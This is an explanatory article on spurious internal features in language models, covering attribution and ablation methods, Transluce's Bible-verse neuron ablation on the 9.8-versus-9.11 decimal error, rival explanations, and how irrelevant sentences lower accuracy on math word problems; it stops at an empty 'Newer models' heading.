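# Spurious internal features and their effect on language model reasoning

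## What a spurious internal feature is and how one is tested

A spurious internal feature is a part of a language model's internal activity that is irrelevant to the question but still changes the model's answer. For example, some models answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, and neurons that normally respond to Bible verses are active while they process the question. Researchers have looked for such features in arithmetic, word problems, multiple-choice tests and judgements about people, and have tried to make models more accurate by removing them. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

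### The parts of a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks.

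The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time and consists of neurons, usually thousands per layer. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

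For a question with two candidate answers, the logit difference is a useful measure: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head and neuron adds separately to this difference, apart from a rescaling step at the end, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

A feature is anything inside the model that represents a property of the text. It can be a single neuron, a direction, or a unit in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which some property varies. Researchers often find one by averaging the stream over texts that have the property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAEs that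 Arora and colleagues used have eight times as many features as the vector has entries, and nearly all of these features are zero on any one token.

### Active, influential, harmful

A feature is spurious on a given question if its content has no bearing on the right answer but it changes the model's answer anyway. Irrelevant activity alone does not make a feature spurious, because a model always has plenty of it. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of them very niche. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has neurons for a token in the terms-and-conditions footer of the shopping site Etsy. If such a neuron fires during an arithmetic question and nothing downstream depends on it, it is not spurious. A feature that changes the answer because it represents the size of the numbers is not spurious either, since their size is relevant to the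 sum.

Researchers can test whether a feature changes the model's answer by altering the feature while the model runs. No intervention on the model can show whether the feature's content is relevant, so someone has to judge that by reading the texts that activate the feature and interpreting what it represents.

Discussions of these features often conflate three claims that need different evidence. Showing that a feature is *active* requires only a reading of its activation, ideally compared with its activation on similar questions that the model gets right. Showing that it *affects the output* requires an intervention, which means changing this activation, letting the rest of the model run as usual, and checking whether the logits change. Showing that its *net effect is harmful* requires repeating the intervention over a whole set of questions and counting how many errors it corrects and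 how many right answers it spoils. If removing the feature corrects 12 answers in a hundred and spoils 11, the feature clearly affects the output, but a net gain of one answer is weak evidence that it is harmful.

A feature can harm performance without being spurious. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task, so that disrupting them raises it, but this alone does not show that the heads represent anything irrelevant. An irrelevant feature can also help by luck. For example, a feature that favours 9.11 over 9.8 favours the wrong answer when the question is about decimals, but the right one when it is about software versions.

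### A toy example

Suppose four features determine the logit difference when a model compares 9.8 with 9.11. Positive values favour the right answer, 9.8. The climbing feature is there because some rock-climbing grades look like decimals.

| Feature | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2 | +1 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Date | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
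| Bible verse | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Climbing | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The contributions sum to −0.5, so the model answers 9.11. Removing the verse feature raises the total to +0.5, and the model answers correctly. Removing the climbing feature changes nothing, although it is four times as active as the verse feature and would come first in a ranking by activation.

Removing the date feature also corrects the answer, and by a wider margin. The model errs because the date and verse features together outweigh magnitude, so removing either is enough. An experimenter who tested only the verse feature would see the error disappear but could not conclude that verses were its main cause.

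Steering, which means raising or lowering a feature to change the output, is even weaker evidence of where an error comes from. Raising the magnitude feature from 2 to 3 again gives a total of +0.5, even though both spurious features are still in place.

The example also depends on where the threshold lies. If the date feature had an activation of 5, the total would start at −1.5, and removing the verse feature would bring it to −0.5. The verse feature's effect on the score would be the same, but the model would still be wrong, so accuracy would not change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can hide a real contributor that doesn't change the answer, and can give all the credit to one of many contributors because it happens to change the answer. They prefer the logit difference for exploratory work, but it can mislead in experiments on wrong answers. When a model starts out favouring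 the wrong answer, any crude damage that brings it closer to favouring neither answer will improve the logit difference.

### Attribution as an estimate

The contributions in the table are attributions. For a feature with activation *a* and a chosen output *L*, here the logit difference,

attribution = *a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*

where ∂*L*/∂*a*, the gradient, is the rate at which *L* changes as *a* changes slightly. The climbing feature gets 8 × 0 = 0 and the verse feature gets 2 × (−0.5) = −1. Setting a feature to zero should change *L* by roughly minus its attribution, which for the verse feature is a gain of 1.

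Researchers use this estimate because the direct test is slow, requiring a separate run of the model for each feature removed. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. One backward pass yields the gradients for all of them. Nanda's post introduced attribution patching, the version of the method that compares two prompts. Nanda presented it as a way to generate hypotheses and suggested checking the top candidates by direct intervention.

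The estimate is exact in the toy example because each feature's effect is linear, but real networks are nonlinear. The gradient gives the slope at the feature's present activation, while ablation removes the feature by setting its activation to zero, and the slope may change between those two points. Suppose the verse feature's effect on the score grew to −1 as its activation rose from 0 to 1, then levelled off. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, yet removing the feature still raises the score by 1. Now suppose the effect were −0.25*a*², where *a* is the activation. At an activation of 2 the effect is again −1, but the slope is −1 and the attribution is −2, twice the real effect.

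Both kinds of error occur in practice. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution overlooks important components where attention has saturated, which is the levelling-off case. They also found that it can miss components whose direct effect and effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in estimating one effect can then make the estimated total far too small. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true size.

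*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and only a little to the component itself. Across fourteen model-task pairs, the average error on the five most important components was between about 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution.

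Integrated Gradients gives a better estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version that scores all components at once. Averaging the slope between 0 and 2 gives the correct −1 in both of the bent examples above. The method needs several backward passes instead of one, and estimates for many components at once remain approximate. Attribution is therefore good for drawing up a shortlist, but showing that a feature affects the answer still requires an intervention.

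### What "removing" a feature means

*Zero ablation*, the simplest method, sets the activation to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the two standard objections to it, that zero is an arbitrary value and that setting activations to zero can put the model in a state far from anything it normally computes. For example, if a neuron's activation is usually 1.5, setting it to zero puts the neuron in an unusual state rather than turning it off.

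*Mean ablation* sets the activation to its average over a collection of texts. This removes whatever varies across the collection and keeps whatever is constant. An experimenter can therefore honestly report different results depending on the collection chosen. If the verse feature averages 1.5 over comparisons of numbers, mean ablation in the toy example raises the total only to −0.25, and the model still answers incorrectly. If the average comes from ordinary prose, where the feature is nearly always at zero, mean ablation corrects the answer.

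*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from another run of the model. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about which landmark it is. Patching is more precise than deleting the activations entirely because it leaves what the two prompts share unchanged. In the toy example, the other run might be a comparison that the model gets right, where the verse feature's activation is 0.5. Inserting that value gives a total of +0.25 and a right answer.

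Experimenters often repeat the patch with many source texts, a procedure called resample ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues stress in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that resample ablation averages the *effects* of many real activations, whereas mean ablation inserts one average activation that the model may never produce.

*Projecting out* a direction is the counterpart of zero ablation for features that are not single neurons. With *h* for the residual stream and *d* for a direction of length one,

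*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*) *d*

The product *d* · *h* measures how far the stream points along *d*, and the formula subtracts that much along *d*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the same operation to the output weights of chosen neurons and heads, so that they can no longer write along the direction. Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength, so the stream shifts by the same amount wherever it started.

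All of these methods can miss a feature when they test features one at a time. If the magnitude feature in the toy example contributed 0.8 instead of 2, the total would be −1.7 and would stay negative after removing either the date or the verse feature. Only removing both would correct the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to describe the same problem, in which either of two components is enough to produce a result, so removing just one has no effect. Even when removing a feature improves the answer, the reason may be unrelated to what the feature supposedly represents.

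### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more properties than it has neurons. Because most of these properties rarely occur together, one neuron can help represent several, and the pattern of activity across many neurons distinguishes them.

A label such as "Bible verse" describes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, but the same neuron might also respond to clock times or to section numbers in contracts. Ablating the neuron removes all of these responses at once. If the model's answer then improves, the measured improvement is real, but "thoughts of scripture interfere with arithmetic" may be the wrong explanation.

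Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely to get around this problem by finding units with one meaning each. SAEs help, but Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The dictionary reproduces the original activations imperfectly and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may be split over several units. A specific unit may also absorb cases that a more general one should cover, so SAE features can end up polysemantic too.

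They also found that raw neurons are more useful for analysis than their reputation suggests. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, leaving about 200 neurons unchanged and setting every other neuron to its average preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Neurons are therefore a workable unit for causal experiments. However, the result does not show that any of the 200 has a single meaning, and we need to know what a feature means to call it spurious.

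### Shortcut learning

Researchers knew that models rely on cues that merely correlate with the right answer long before anyone examined individual neurons for this reliance. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that associates certain keywords with certain options in a multiple-choice test and does badly when that association no longer holds. This behaviour is called shortcut learning, and experimenters can establish it without looking inside the model, by changing the cue and observing the answers.

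The internal question is which features carry the cue to the answer. There may be no short list, because a shortcut can be spread over hundreds of features that each matter very little. A spurious feature also need not come from a shortcut. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a neuron that responds to verses might have learned an ordering that is right for scripture and wrong for decimals, which would be a shortcut of sorts. But the neuron might instead fire on decimals because it has a second, unrelated function, in which case the model never learned a misleading cue. Ablating the neuron would give the same result in both cases. Fu and colleagues similarly point out that when an intervention meant to remove shortcuts improves accuracy, the gain does not by itself establish which kind of reliance was reduced, or whether the intervention corrected the fault rather than compensating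 for it.

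## Bible-verse neurons and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Many people learned in July 2024 that leading language models often failed to pick the larger of two short decimals. Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, drew attention to the problem on X. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

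ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave the wrong answer at first and the right one after users added "in terms of numerical value" to the question, according to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). So these systems could compare decimals, but the plain question didn't always lead them to do it. They may have been treating the numbers as software versions, dates or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

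Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked for this confusion inside a model. In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues published *Monitor*, which describes a tool of the same name that shows which neurons are active while a model answers. One of their demonstrations used the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11, and it remains the best-known example behind the claim that irrelevant features can impair a model's reasoning.

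### How Monitor finds suspect neurons

Monitor works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336). That is too many to interpret by hand, so Transluce had language models write the descriptions. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They ran Llama on text from a million chat conversations and a large collection of web pages, and for each neuron they kept the excerpts on which it was most active. Neurons in this model can also have negative activations, so the team kept a separate set of excerpts on which each neuron's activation was most negative.

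A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read 10 to 20 of these excerpts and proposed a description, repeating this until the neuron had 25 candidates. Another model, the simulator, received only a candidate description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. Choi and colleagues kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. This step can filter out descriptions that are plausible but wrong. For example, one neuron in the last layer responds to the letters in "stable" rather than to the idea of stability. A description about stability and reliability scored only 0.08 for this neuron, while one about "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

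On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which might have given them an advantage, but they also scored slightly higher (0.38 against 0.34) with a simulator that had no such training.

A user can ask Llama a question, select some tokens, and see a list of neurons with their descriptions. Monitor ranks the neurons by activation or by attribution to a chosen output. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning that used the tool, reconstructs the activation score from Monitor's source code. In this reconstruction, each positive activation is divided by an extreme value that the neuron exceeds on only about one token in 100,000. A neuron with an activation of 1 and an extreme value of 1 therefore ranks above a neuron with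 an activation of 2 and an extreme value of 4. The activation ranking favours neurons whose activation is unusually high for them, which helps users find odd concepts but does not measure their influence on the answer.

A list of hundreds of descriptions is still hard to read, so Monitor includes what Transluce calls an AI linter, named after the programs that flag suspicious lines in computer code. The linter is a language model that groups related descriptions into clusters and points out clusters that look out of place. For the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11, it found clusters about the September 11th attacks and Bible verses.

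The user can then intervene by typing a phrase, such as "Bible verses". Monitor uses only the neurons' written descriptions to select the 500 that best match the phrase, about one neuron in 900. It then sets their activations to zero (zero ablation) while the model answers again.

### The test on 1,280 comparisons

One corrected answer would be weak evidence, so Meng and colleagues repeated the ablation on 1,280 questions. Each question was a comparison of two numbers X.Y and X.Z, such as 7.6 and 7.12, where Y ran from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13.

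| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set of suspects | 79% or 77% |

Meng and colleagues report 79% for the combined set in their table but 77% in their text. The discrepancy hardly matters, since both figures are only slightly above the result for Bible verses alone.

Removing the verse neurons adds about 270 right answers and eliminates nearly half of the errors. If the questions were independent, chance alone would move a score of 55% by about 1.4 percentage points, so this gain looks too large to be noise, unlike the changes from removing random neurons. But the questions contain only sixteen combinations of endings, each appearing 80 times on average, so they are not really independent. An ablation that shifts the model from "11" towards "8" would probably correct many answers at once.

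Neurons for rock climbing also fired on the comparisons, but they turned out not to matter.

The experiment shows that the verse neurons have a harmful net effect on the model's answers to these questions. It is still uncertain whether the harm has anything to do with the Bible.

### What the ablation may have removed

Meng and colleagues suggest that the model might suffer from general distraction, meaning that too many concepts are active at once and removing a large group of them helps regardless of what they represent. The climbing neurons are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because they were active and removing them did not help. Random neurons are a weaker test, because most would have little activity on a question about decimals, so setting them to zero changes little. A control using other neurons that are just as active on these questions would be much more informative.

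They also warn that the neurons may have several meanings. Choi and colleagues scored each neuron's description mostly on the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, plus a few random ones, and they acknowledge that the descriptions do not cover a neuron's full behaviour. They add that neurons with high attribution can have activations below the range that the descriptions cover. The neurons that matter most to an answer may therefore be responding to something that their descriptions leave out. They also mention "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content, and suggest that several concepts may share the same neurons.

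The size of the set makes the label even less certain. Monitor always takes the best 500 matches, regardless of how many neurons respond specifically to verses. Lower-ranked matches could include neurons for religious writing in general, or for any reference with two numbers separated by a punctuation mark. Neurons of the second kind would be obviously connected to decimals, and "Bible verses" would mislabel them.

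*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a later study of the base version of the same model, shows how a neuron's apparent subject can hide a general role in arithmetic. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out base-10 addition. The study found them by measuring how much of each neuron's output lies in the part of the residual stream that carries the sum, without using descriptions of the neurons. The neurons involved in calculations with cyclic concepts, such as hours, were almost all among the same 28. An automatic description of such a neuron might mention clock times, and a linter might then flag the neuron as irrelevant to a sum, although the model needs it to add.

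*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that setting these 28 neurons to zero reduces accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports 86% accuracy when the 28 are kept and all the other neurons in that layer are removed. A random sample of 500 neurons from the whole model would include at least one of the 28 only about 3% of the time. A set of neurons chosen because their descriptions mention numbered passages might well be more likely to include neurons that handle numbers, and a comparison with random neurons can't rule that out.

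Meng and colleagues also caution that their result may reflect overfitting, because they found the suspect concepts by looking at a few failures and then tested them on very similar questions. Choosing the best of several phrases could inflate a score by a few points, but hardly by 21. The more serious possibility is that the improvement is real for endings from 6 to 13 but does not extend to decimals in general.

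### Every right answer was the shorter number

The choice of pairs is another problem, because in all 1,280 questions the larger number has one digit after the decimal point and the smaller number has two. An ablation that made the model favour shorter decimals would raise the score even if it didn't improve the model's reasoning. This objection comes from inspecting the pairs, and no published critique seems to make it.

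This could plausibly happen when the model has written "9." as the start of its answer and must choose between "8" and "11". Suppose some of the 500 neurons raise the logits of two-digit numbers after a number and a punctuation mark, because chapter-and-verse references often continue that way. Setting those neurons to zero would lower the logit of "11" and make "8" more likely, even if the model never compared the two numbers. Setting the random neurons to zero would not have this effect unless they also happened to promote two-digit numbers.

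A few more questions would separate the explanations. The table shows the answer that each would predict if it alone determined the model's choice.

| Question | Correct | Verse order | Preference for shorter decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger: 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| Smaller: 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Larger: 9.3 or 9.47 | 9.47 | 9.47 | 9.3 |
| Larger: 9.38 or 9.62 | 9.62 | 9.62 | no preference |

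Asking the model which number is smaller is the most direct test because it uses the same pairs. If the verse neurons make the model place 9.8 before 9.11, removing them should help it correctly answer 9.11. If removing them only makes the model prefer short decimals, it should answer 9.8 more often and score lower.

Pairs such as 9.3 and 9.47 test whether the ablation does damage. Verse order gives the right answer for these pairs, so a model that relies on it should already do well. After the ablation, a model that can compare decimals properly should still do well, while one that now favours short decimals should start to fail. Pairs whose decimals are equally long, such as 9.38 and 9.62, would detect more general damage to number comparison. An experimenter should also present each pair in both orders, in case the ablation changes how often the model chooses the first number.

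### Sandoval's account of the prompt format

A rival explanation is that the prompt's format causes the error. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The model was wrong 100% of the time in the Q&A format, which puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the next line. It was never wrong in the simple format, which has only "Answer:" after the question. It was wrong 95% of the time with Meta's official chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns.

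If this is right, the digits 9.11 can't cause the error by themselves, because the Q&A and simple prompts contain the same numbers and almost the same words. The verse neurons might still contribute, but something in the format would have to determine whether they lead to the wrong answer.

Sandoval tried to locate that influence by patching activations from the simple prompt into the Q&A prompt. Replacing the whole output of a late layer produced gibberish. Replacing only the output of the attention block in layer 10 produced the right answer, while the same replacement in layer 9 or layer 11 did not. Patching in the reverse direction, from the Q&A prompt into the simple one, produced the error.

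He also tested neurons directly, using Monitor's code to find some that fire on the tokens of "9.11". Their activity was similar whether the model answered correctly or not. The most active neuron had an activation of 1.68 in the simple format and 1.80 in the chat format. Steering eight such neurons towards their values in the simple format did not correct the answer. This is some evidence against the idea that the error occurs because a few stray neurons switch on. It doesn't contradict Transluce's result, which involved 500 neurons chosen by description. Later layers can also use the same neuron activity differently in two prompts.

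Sandoval's evidence is much weaker than it looks. He reports 1,000 trials for his main results, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair. But he ran the model at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, so 1,000 runs contain about as much information as one. This also makes the 95% error rate for the chat format hard to explain, since identical answers would give a rate of 0% or 100%. In a comparison with other models, he reports error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs each, which is impossible because ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

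The real sample is only five different number pairs. The model made the error in the Q&A format on two of them, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11. The transplant repaired the first but not the second. The model was right in both formats on the other three pairs, so there was nothing to repair. Sandoval nevertheless describes the intervention as successful on four pairs out of five. The model also got 8.7 against 8.12 right, although the endings of that pair are within the ranges that Meng and colleagues used, so the error is not consistent even among closely related questions.

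His account of the layer at which the model's answer is determined has a different problem. He used the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if it were the final layer. At layer 25, the token "9" became the top prediction in the simple format but had a probability of only 0.3% in the Q&A format. Sandoval treats "9" as the start of the correct answer, 9.8, but it is also the start of 9.11, so its probability can't show which answer is more likely. Comparing the probabilities of "8" and "11" after "9." would be more informative. The probability of "9" in the simple format is also unclear, since he gives it as 22.2% in one place and 58.5% in another.

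Sandoval's claims about which attention heads can repair the answer contradict each other. He reports that transplanting any eight even-numbered heads of the 32 in layer 10 repairs it, that seven are too few, and that odd-numbered heads never work. Elsewhere in the paper, he states that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success. One table gives a success rate of 0% for a single head, but a figure gives 100% for each even-numbered head used alone.

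There are other reasons to doubt the pattern. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. A division between even and odd heads would therefore need a special explanation, and Sandoval offers none. He describes testing every combination of one to sixteen heads in each group, with 50 trials per combination, which would require about 6.6 million runs. But in his summary he mentions more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing, with one prompt processed at a time.

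The description of the experiment also leaves it unclear what the intervention was. In some places Sandoval describes replacing the output of the attention block. In others he describes a different intervention, replacing the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. He matched the two prompts by position, but the opening "Q:" shifts every word after it, so some activations would have gone to the wrong word. One appendix even lists the Q&A prompt as the format that reliably gives the right answer.

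The observation that changing the format reverses the answer on 9.8 against 9.11 deserves more confidence than the proposed mechanism, because anyone with a copy of the model can check it. A useful next experiment would be to repeat Transluce's ablation in both formats on the full set of pairs. If the format affects the answer through the verse neurons, removing them should shrink the difference in accuracy between formats. If the neurons are a separate source of error, removing them should raise accuracy in both formats and leave the difference about the same.

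### Reading 11 as a whole number

A simpler explanation than Bible verses or formatting is that the model may be comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, and 11 is more than 8. Some models write out this reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, writes that both numbers begin with 9, compares 11 with 8, and answers that 9.11 is larger.

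The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to tokenization. Many models split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", so the digits after the point become the same token as the whole number eleven. This may contribute, but it can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5 gives every digit its own token and still makes the error. Also, adding "in terms of numerical value" to the prompt corrected ChatGPT's and Kimi's answers without changing how the numbers were split.

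Research on how models represent numbers helps explain why place value might be a weak point. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) begins with the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding several numbers. The model's wrong answers tended to have one wrong digit, and most were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A system that stored numbers as noisy quantities would be more likely to miss by 1 or 2.

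The same pattern appeared in comparisons of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. The model was right on 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it were comparing sizes, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

To look at the representation itself, Levy and Geva trained probes, small models that try to read a property from the residual stream. Their probes placed each digit *t* on a circle:

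circle(*t*) = (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

The digits are spaced evenly around the circle, so 9 is next to 0 and each digit is opposite the one that differs from it by 5. The probes used a separate circle for each digit and recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases typically did no better than 20%, and a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral 7B's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, while Llama 3's makes any number up to 999 a single token, so tokenization alone does not produce the representation.

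A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also intervened on the model. They gave it a number plus zero, which it would normally repeat, and reversed the residual stream along the two directions of one digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit without changing the others, turning 375 into 325 if applied to the tens. The model produced the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its outputs were close to it. A random number would be correct about 0.1% of the time. So the model does use these digit representations, but it probably uses others too.

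Sandoval cites this research as an explanation of the decimal error, which goes further than the evidence. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions for later. A digit-by-digit representation also doesn't by itself favour 9.11. A model that compared the first digits after the point, 8 and 1, would answer correctly. The error appears only if the model lines the digits up from the right, as it would for whole numbers, and so compares the 8 with the final 1 of 11 and counts the other 1 as a ten.

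Models may also fail to use a comparison they have already made. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the larger number only 55% of the time, but a probe trained on its internal activity identified the larger number 95% of the time. The tested models made no errors on pairs written in the same notation. Two of the other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number in mixed pairs, regardless of the values. An accuracy near 50% can therefore come from a preference for one position rather than confusion about what the numbers mean.

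This gap between internal information and the answer could arise because irrelevant features outweigh a correct comparison, or because the comparison is in a form that later layers can't easily use. Yuchi and colleagues point out that they did not alter the representations while the models were answering, so their probes cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The whole-number explanation and the Bible-verse explanation are closely related. Verses follow whole-number order after the colon, so both explanations predict the same mistakes on decimals. The verse neurons might be part of how the model treats the numbers on either side of the point as separate counts, as is also correct for software versions and numbered sections. In that case the neurons could still fairly be called "irrelevant to decimals", but the error would have little to do with the Bible in particular. Testing the ablation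 on version numbers would help to decide. Removing the neurons should make the model worse at judging whether version 9.11 is newer than version 9.8 if they support whole-number readings in general, but should make no difference if they concern only scripture.

### Replications and newer models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the Bible-verse ablation. Steinhardt presented Monitor's explanation of the decimal error in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, but he is one of the tool's creators. The closest outside support is an anecdote about a different mistake. A user commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and the model answered zero. Monitor showed clusters about Indian cities and currency, presumably because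 "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This was a single question with no control, so suppressing other neurons might have worked as well.

The error has largely disappeared from the strongest models. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number in a list, sorting numbers and choosing the interval containing a number. The researchers call these tasks effectively solved, though they could not rule out that some commercial systems used a calculator.

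Individual examples from 2026 models are consistent with this. In *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll of models by the software vendor Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly, most of them by rewriting 9.9 as 9.90. Four slightly older models also compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in Opper's Japanese-language poll, *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*. Each poll shows only one answer per model, and the question is now so famous that the models may have learned its answer specifically. The developers do not publish these models' weights, so outsiders cannot check whether verse neurons still fire on decimals without affecting the answer or have stopped firing on them.

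Some newer models have made the opposite mistake and read version numbers as decimals. When the software evaluator 16x Eval asked which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its answer by treating the numbers as decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated them as decimals.

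## Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

A comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 contains nothing about the Bible, so Meng and colleagues had to infer from neuron descriptions what might be misleading the model. Word problems allow a more controlled experiment because researchers can put the irrelevant material into the question themselves. They usually add a distractor, a sentence or clause that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and measure how far accuracy falls. They can then look inside the model for whatever connects the distractor to the wrong answer.

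### Early tests

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen et al., 2023) introduced a test called GSM-IC. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and used templates to write irrelevant sentences for each. One problem is to find how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides, and an added sentence gives the distance her neighbour travels to the bus station. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the correct answers.

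Given one worked example, Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was about something unrelated, such as a person's shoe size.

The distractors made the model less reliable, but it could usually still solve the problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88.1%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also raised accuracy, from 72.4% to 77.8%.

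Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote distractors that seem to call for a calculation. They named this test GSM-NoOp because the added clause requires no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

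Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. They suggested that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

Some of the distractors are debatable, however. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also assume that the donations matter because the question mentions them, so a wrong answer could come from a reasonable reading of an odd question.

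### Newer models

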